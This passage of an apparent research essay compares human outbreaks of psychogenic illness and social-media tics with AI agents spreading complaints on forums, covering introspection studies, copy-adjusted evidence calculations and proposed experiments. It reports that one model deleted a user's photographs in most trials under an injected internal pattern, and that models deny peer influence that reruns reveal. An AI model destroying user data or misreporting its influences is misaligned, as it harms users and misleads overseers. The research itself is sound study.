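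The few existing comparisons disagree. *Functional tic-like behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Prato, Saia and colleagues, 2023) found that 4 of 11 patients with functional tics at a clinic in Catania had followed an influencer with tics, compared with 21 of 232 patients with ordinary tics (9%). The second group was about two and a half years younger on average, so they may have used social media less. The paper's table of individual cases shows that 6 of the 11 had neither followed such an influencer nor known anyone with tics. A Calgary study found no significant difference in exposure between 35 patients with functional tics, people with Tourette syndrome and healthy controls.

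People may also look for videos about tics because they already have tics, in which case the symptoms came before the exposure. Of 16 patients at a North Carolina clinic who gave details of the timing, ten had watched tic videos before their symptoms began, two only afterwards and four not at all.

Most viewers never developed tics. By December 2021 the German channel had 2.21 million subscribers, and the Hannover clinic had diagnosed one patient for every 50,000 of them. Other clinics saw cases too, and many people never see a doctor, but even a hundred times as many cases would be only 0.2% of subscribers. A household survey of 9,253 people in Germany found that between 0.17% and 0.36% reported symptoms that fitted the illness. None of them had ever been formally diagnosed with a functional disorder, and Gary and colleagues rate the survey's quality as low.

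Even with such low rates, the videos could have a large effect on the few people who are susceptible to them. But no controlled study has tested this by assigning people to watch either tic videos or other videos and counting who developed tics. With a risk near 0.2%, the experiment would need tens of thousands of participants, and it would be hard to justify deliberately exposing teenagers to a suspected cause of illness.

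### How patients recover

Most patients improve, but there is little evidence on why. Prato and colleagues followed their 11 patients for a year. The average score on a standard scale of tic severity fell from 32.5 to 24.4, and five patients improved by at least a quarter. The researchers call the change significant in their abstract but report a *p*-value of 0.18 in their results, so it could easily be due to chance. All 11 patients received cognitive behavioural therapy, and there was no untreated group, so the study cannot show whether the therapy helped.

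Gary and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and found none that followed patients forward in time alongside a comparison group. The larger follow-ups are somewhat encouraging. In Calgary, 83 patients improved on average over a year, though 19% to 25% got worse in each six-month period. In Hannover, 23 of 30 patients were much better or free of symptoms after about two years, and none was worse. The Hannover patients who changed their social media use did no better or worse than the rest. This suggests that watching the videos may matter more for starting symptoms than for keeping them going, although 30 patients are too few to be sure.

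### Self-diagnosis and online communities

*The tic in TikTok and (where) all systems go* (Giedinghagen, 2022) discusses adolescents who diagnose themselves with dissociative identity disorder (formerly multiple personality disorder) after watching influencers who say they have it. Some may have a functional illness, like the tics, while others may have something closer to factitious disorder, in which a person feigns illness, often for attention or care. Giedinghagen proposes a single term, "social media associated abnormal illness behavior", that leaves the cause open.

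Illness content can also mislead people about what an illness looks like. Casaletto and colleagues describe a study in which researchers judged the 100 most-viewed videos tagged "tourettes" atypical of the syndrome because they showed so much swearing, aggression and self-injury. A teenager with sudden, violent tics could watch them and wrongly conclude that she has Tourette syndrome. Five of the 32 Hannover patients still insisted they had it after the clinic explained their diagnosis.

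Foulkes and Andrews raised the broader possibility in 2023 that mental health awareness efforts may increase the number of problems people report. Reports could rise because ill people recognise their condition or because healthy people start to describe ordinary distress as illness. Suppose that 10 of 100 pupils have an anxiety disorder both before and after an awareness campaign. Before it, four of the ten and two healthy pupils report having one. Afterwards, seven of the ten and twelve healthy pupils do. The campaign has reached three more pupils who needed help, but total reports have risen from 6 to 19 and the share that are correct has fallen from 67% to 37%.

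Martindale and Mink point out that online communities can also help people who are ill by offering company during isolation, a place to share experiences and teach others, and contact with fellow patients they might never meet locally. But they warn that the attention people get there may also set off or prolong tics. In Hannover, 11 of the 32 patients had posted their own symptoms online, describing them as tics or Tourette syndrome, and 18 received extra attention because of their illness, from family and friends or online.

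Clinics have also used the internet for treatment. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a single two-and-a-half-hour remote session to teach 58 children with functional tics and their families about the condition and how to manage it. Families reported a large improvement towards their own goals, and 81% of parents found the session helpful. This study had no comparison group either.

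## How far the human comparison holds

In outbreaks of psychogenic illness and of tics that spread online, doctors could watch a student collapse or film a patient's tics, but anyone who finds a dozen agents posting the same complaint usually has only the text. The table compares people in these outbreaks with agents.

| | People in outbreaks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the spread | Sight, sound and talk, and for tics also video | Text that enters the context |
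| The first case | One conspicuous person, sometimes with a physical illness | An agent with a real fault, a person's prompt or an experimenter's script |
| Who is susceptible | A minority, mostly girls and young women | Depends on the model, how unsure it is and how the prompt describes its peers |
| How long it lasts without exposure | About a day for anxiety symptoms, and weeks to years for abnormal movements | Probably until someone clears the context, unless the agent saved a note |
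| What they share beforehand | A school or workplace, stress, beliefs about illness | Often the same model and the same standard files |
| Signs besides the report | Fainting, fast breathing, movements that others can see | Internal activity and later behaviour, which forum readers mostly can't see |

### First cases and shared origins

Tarafder and colleagues note that the first patient in a human outbreak sometimes has a physical problem, so the first complaint may be accurate even if the alarm that follows is not. An agent's complaint can likewise begin with a real fault, such as a broken tool, or, on a public forum, with a person.

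Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concluded that people had driven nearly all of the Moltbook posts about consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans that drew worldwide news coverage. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign that the owner had prompted the agent. This method detects when a person stepped in, but not who chose the words, because an agent can post on schedule while following a standing instruction to write about its own consciousness.

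Pupils at one school share a building and often a belief about the cause of an illness, yet most of them stay well, so researchers can compare those who fall ill with those who don't. Copies of one model are the same system and have the same chance of complaining when given the same context. Any differences between them come from their contexts and from random sampling, so it makes more sense to ask which models are susceptible than which copies are.

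Agents can also end up alike because similar agents gather in one place. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook submolts for about 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and significantly less alike in 8. Long-time posters did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the submolt they joined, and agents that wrote like the rest stayed active longer. In this way, the share of complaining agents in a submolt could rise from two in ten to eight in ten without any agent changing.

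The evidence for sorting has two gaps. Newcomers may have read the board and adjusted to it before their first post. A first post on a trading board will also resemble other posts there simply because they share a topic. On another agent platform, *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) found both sorting and adjustment. Agents first formed ties with others whose writing had a similarly masculine or feminine style, then adjusted their own style towards their peers'.

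### What happens when the exposure stops

Among people, how long symptoms last depends on the kind of symptom. Martindale and Mink report that anxiety symptoms typically end within 24 hours, while abnormal movements develop over weeks to months and then gradually fade. Some last much longer. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness* that only seven of 30 Hannover tic patients were symptom-free after about two years.

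Agents have no obvious counterpart to those patients' slow recovery. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent whose job was to set an Islamic prayer schedule and which then answered another agent's post from an Islamic perspective. The blog suggests that this outlook would last until the agent's context changed, which is a guess but fits how agents work. Tics that continue long after a person stops watching the videos probably reflect a change in the person. If an agent repeats a complaint after its context is cleared, the more likely explanations are a saved note, a fault that is still there, or a habit the model had before it read anything.

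### Whether a caught complaint is evidence

An owner might dismiss an agent's complaint because the agent caught it from others. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent complained because other agents had complained.
2. It would therefore have complained whatever state it was in.
3. So its complaint is no evidence about its state.

"State" means the condition the complaint describes, such as being stuck on an impossible task or having a particular pattern of internal activity. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. The third step follows from the second, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because reading the other complaints may have put the agent in that state or prompted it to mention a state it was already in.

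In psychogenic illness, exposure really changes people's state, as when a girl faints after seeing a classmate faint. Siamisang and colleagues distinguish such symptoms from malingering because the patients can't control them. Sapkota and colleagues describe children in Nepal who saw a dark figure trying to strangle them just before they collapsed, and who usually remembered nothing of the episode afterwards. When investigators find that an illness spread socially, they have reason to stop looking for a poison, but not to conclude that the children were well.

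Contagion may also shape only how a complaint is expressed. An earlier study by Sapkota's team, in one Nepalese village, suggested that spirit possession gave people a way to express distress they already had. Similarly, an agent that has failed the same test nine times might copy another agent's phrase about despair to describe its own failures.

In Asch's experiments, by contrast, many of the students who went along with the group did so without believing its answer. They suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, or had been fooled by an optical illusion. Some students who held out came to believe that the majority was right, but kept giving their own, correct answers because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

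The spread of a complaint is therefore compatible with either case. In outbreaks, investigators can check for the symptoms themselves and sometimes don't find them, as with most of the fevers reported in McMinnville. Asch could interview his subjects, but interviewing a model is less reliable because models often deny that their peers influenced them even when a rerun without the peers shows that they did.

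### Imitation or a report of something inside

Some people explain agents' complaints as imitation of their training data. A forum user who posts as maddi argues that models trained on human text will converge on whatever has held attention online, including existential angst, religion and conflict, once they share a space with votes and replies. The Common Reader's *Moltbook*, an essay about the forum, quotes an agent that similarly attributed other agents' talk of "token slavery" to "pattern-matching from human history's messier parts". That remark is weak support, since an agent could have picked up the explanation in the same way as the complaints.

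There is also evidence against the part of maddi's argument about votes, since Li, Li and Zhou found that Moltbook agents didn't move towards the posts with the most votes. The part about training is harder to dismiss, because it predicts that agents will complain in similar words even if they haven't read each other. But learning a complaint from human text doesn't make it false, just as people learn the word "headache" from others and then use it to report headaches.

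On the other side are researchers who have found that models can sometimes report their internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a language model because it was trained to do so is accurate, but hasn't inspected anything.
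- The influence is internal and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
- The model registers the state before or while it reports it, and doesn't just turn an impulse into words.

Most complaints on a forum would probably not meet the third condition. An agent that reads its own log of nine failures and writes that it is frustrated may be drawing the same conclusion as any other reader of the log. Its complaint is still evidence that something is wrong with the task, but not that the agent has special knowledge of itself.

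The usual test of the second condition is concept injection, in which researchers add a known pattern to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. In one example from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the pattern was for writing in capitals, and the model could sensibly describe it in some trials. The survey also describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests the first model had some inside knowledge. But models' judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. The survey calls the evidence mixed.

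Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a state closer to a complaint. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added this pattern while models of 7 to 32 billion parameters did neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. As a control, each model also answered with the pattern removed, seeing only the text it had written while the pattern was active. Any accuracy above the control's would have to come from inside the model.

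The smaller models almost never named the pain. They did so in only one main test, at the highest dose, where Llama-3.1-8B named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials with an added pattern. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness from the models' internal activity with 98% to 100% accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern.

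The experiment shows that a model's reports and its internal activity can be almost unrelated. It doesn't show that the models felt pain, and an artificial pattern may be harder to report than one that arises during ordinary work. After extra training, some of the models reported the pattern correctly on every new task, but they mostly failed to report states they hadn't been trained on. A model's reports therefore seem to depend heavily on what it has learned to report.

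On this evidence, a forum complaint looks more like an answer in Asch's experiment than a faint in a classroom. A complaint takes little effort to produce, and nobody has shown that reading one changes the next agent's state the way seeing a faint changes a pupil's. The resemblance to Asch's experiment is weaker when the agent's work also changes, for instance when it abandons its task after reading about other agents' failures. The changed behaviour is evidence, beyond the complaint, that the agent's state has changed, even if its only reason for acting differently is that the task now looks impossible.

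### Ten complaints and nine copies

Copying affects how strongly agents' complaints count as evidence that they are in some state. Suppose ten agents are either all in the state or all not in it, and each agent judging alone complains 40% of the time in the state and 20% of the time otherwise. A complaint is twice as likely in the state, so one complaint doubles the odds that the agents are in it. Ten independent complaints multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

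Now suppose the first agent judges alone, and each of the other nine copies it 80% of the time and judges alone the remaining 20%. If the first agent complains, the chance that a later agent complains too is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 in the state and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 otherwise. Ten complaints multiply the odds by

2 × (0.88 / 0.84)⁹ ≈ 3.0

The nine later complaints together add less than a second independent complaint would.

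The same calculation applies when every agent reports that it is content or shows no concern. An agent that judges alone makes no complaint 60% of the time when the state is present and 80% of the time when it is absent, so each independent report that all is well multiplies the odds of the state by 0.75. The table starts from even odds.

| What the ten agents write | Odds of the state | Chance of the state |
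|---|---|---|
| Ten independent complaints | × 1,024 | 99.9% |
| One complaint and nine later ones, mostly copied | × 3.0 | 75% |
| Ten independent reports that all is well | ÷ 18 | 5% |
| One such report and nine later ones, mostly copied | ÷ 2.0 | 34% |

The discount for copied complaints applies equally to copied reports of contentment. A report that disagrees with what the agent has read counts in full. If an agent reads the first complaint and still reports that all is well, it can't have been copying, so its report multiplies the odds by 0.75, enough to cancel about six of the mostly copied complaints.

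The result depends on how often agents copy, and even more on whether they copy selectively. If the nine copy only half the time, the ten complaints multiply the odds by about 8. In the sentence-completion experiments, models followed their peers towards words that fitted and ignored words that didn't. If agents likewise copy a complaint 80% of the time when it fits their state and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the ten complaints multiply the odds by about 230 and keep most of their value as evidence, even though the agents influenced one another.

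Even when copies of a model never read each other's answers, their agreement may be weak evidence about their state, because they may share a habit from training. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has given a model the habit of always complaining in a given situation, whatever its state. One complaint multiplies the odds that the model is in the state it complains of by about 1.6, but ten complaints from ten copies leave those odds almost unchanged. Ten out of ten is so unlikely without the habit that the habit becomes the obvious explanation. In Ferrara's main tests, the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B reported in all 17,640 answers that nothing had changed, although a pattern had been added in about half of the cases, so even that many matching reports were no evidence of its state.

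### Tests that could separate the explanations

A researcher can start by rerunning the same agent without the other agents' messages from the thread. The rerun also has to leave out posts the agent wrote after reading the thread, because they could carry the influence. It should keep the agent's task log, which may record a broken tool or failed test that might be the real reason for complaining.

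Researchers can also withhold peer messages from the start, as Usman and Williamson (2026) did in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Twelve agents with assigned characters wrote short posts about technology policy over six rounds. Some groups saw only the topic, while others saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. The feed made the final posts more similar in wording, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment can't separate the effects of the posts and the ranking, but it shows that peers' messages caused some convergence.

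It also found that four hostile accounts did not reliably persuade agents better than one when agents saw the same number of hostile posts. But each agent saw only one hostile post per round in either case, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of seeing four accounts agree at once.

Researchers can also shuffle messages live, by giving an agent a message from a different thread on the same subject but with another tone. If the replies follow the new tone, the message is influencing them. This is a stronger test than the one Ben chaabane and colleagues ran, because they shuffled the pairs in a finished archive and couldn't change what any agent had read.

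Mixing model families helps show whether agents complain because of a shared disposition. If only one family complains, and does so with or without the thread, its training is the likely cause. If several unconnected families complain about the same tool, the tool is the more likely cause, though the families may still share a disposition because developers train them on much of the same human text. The experimenter should hide which model wrote each message. Cassel and colleagues found that, within a single setting, one model's rate of considerate behaviour could vary by as much as 75 percentage points depending on which model was said to be the recipient. Results may also differ by family. In Usman and Williamson's experiment, the feed increased similarity most for the Qwen models and slightly reduced it for one Gemma model.

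An experiment that varied both the agents' own state and their exposure to complaining peers would show how well a complaint still indicates an agent's state when it may have been picked up from others. The invented figures below give the share of agents that complain.

| | No complaints from peers | Complaints from peers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool works | 5% | 25% |
| Tool is broken | 30% | 50% |

Peers' complaints raise the complaint rate by 20 percentage points whether or not the tool is broken, so the agents do influence each other. A broken tool raises the rate by 25 points with or without peers, so the complaints still depend on the tool. Peer influence makes a complaint weaker evidence that the tool is broken. Without peers, a complaint is six times as likely when the tool is broken as when it works, but with peers it is only twice as likely.

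To test an internal state instead of a broken tool, researchers would have to change the model's internal activity while keeping the text the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this with single agents, injecting a change at different positions and checking whether the model identifies the right position. Adding peers' complaints to such a test would show whether they make a model's reports follow its internal state more or less closely, but nobody seems to have done this.
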